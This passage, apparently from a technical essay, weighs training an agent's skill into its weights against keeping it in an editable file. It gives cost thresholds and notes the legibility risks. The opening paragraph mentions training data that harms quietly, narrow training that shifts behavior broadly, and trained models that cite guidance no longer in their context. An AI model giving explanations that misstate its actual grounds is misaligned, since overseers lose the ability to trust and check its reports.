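Training a skill into the weights avoids the danger of loading a bad file, but bad training data can do similar harm and is harder to find afterward. Narrow training can also change an agent's behavior far outside the task. Reading the agent's explanations may not help, since Liu and colleagues found that some trained models cite guidance that is no longer in their context. An agent whose weights keep changing is even harder to check, because the results of a safety test may no longer hold after the next change. Chan points out in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate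 catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single fixed model.

### How large an advantage would justify giving up legibility?

A developer can put a rough price on being able to read and edit a skill. Suppose staff time costs $100 an hour. Changing a rule takes two hours in a file and 20 hours plus $40 of computing in the weights, so each trained change costs an extra $1,840. With four changes a year, that comes to about $7,400. If the company also spends $10,000 training the skill again for a new base model every 21 months, it pays another $5,700 a year. The total, M, is about $13,100. Training is worthwhile when

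N × (s + p × L) > M

where N is the number of sessions a year, s is the money saved per session, p is the reduction in the share of bad sheets, and L is the cost of a bad sheet.

If training didn't improve quality, it would have to save 72 cents a session to cover M at 50 sessions a day. That is more than the 68 cents a whole session costs on Claude Opus 5.5. Removing the procedure from the prompt saves 2.6 cents a session, which would cover M at about 1,360 sessions a day.

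Moving to a cheaper model changes the result more. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needed training before it could replace Opus, and the switch saved about 65 cents a session, the company would need about 56 sessions a day to break even. Without the cost of rule changes, it would need only 24. A stable procedure is therefore a much better candidate for training than one that changes every quarter.

Better performance can also justify the loss. At 50 sessions a day, training would have to reduce the share of bad sheets by about 14 percentage points if a bad sheet costs $5 to fix, or 1.4 points if it costs $50. Small models have gained far more than 14 points from training on narrow tasks, though often compared with a model that had no skill text or used it badly. If a tenth of the sheets are bad now, the company would need about 7,000 test sheets for each version to detect a 1.4-point gain reliably.

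These thresholds leave out the harm an outdated rule can do if nobody notices it is still in use. A wrongly merged customer record may take a clerk a few minutes to fix, while an outdated limit on payments could cost more than years of savings on tokens. A developer should fine-tune a rule like the payment limit only if the advantage is much larger than the formula requires, or should keep the rule in a file and have a script enforce it. A misspelled search command in a coding agent such as Cursor's does less harm, and a company that handles millions of sessions can spread the cost of retraining across all of them.
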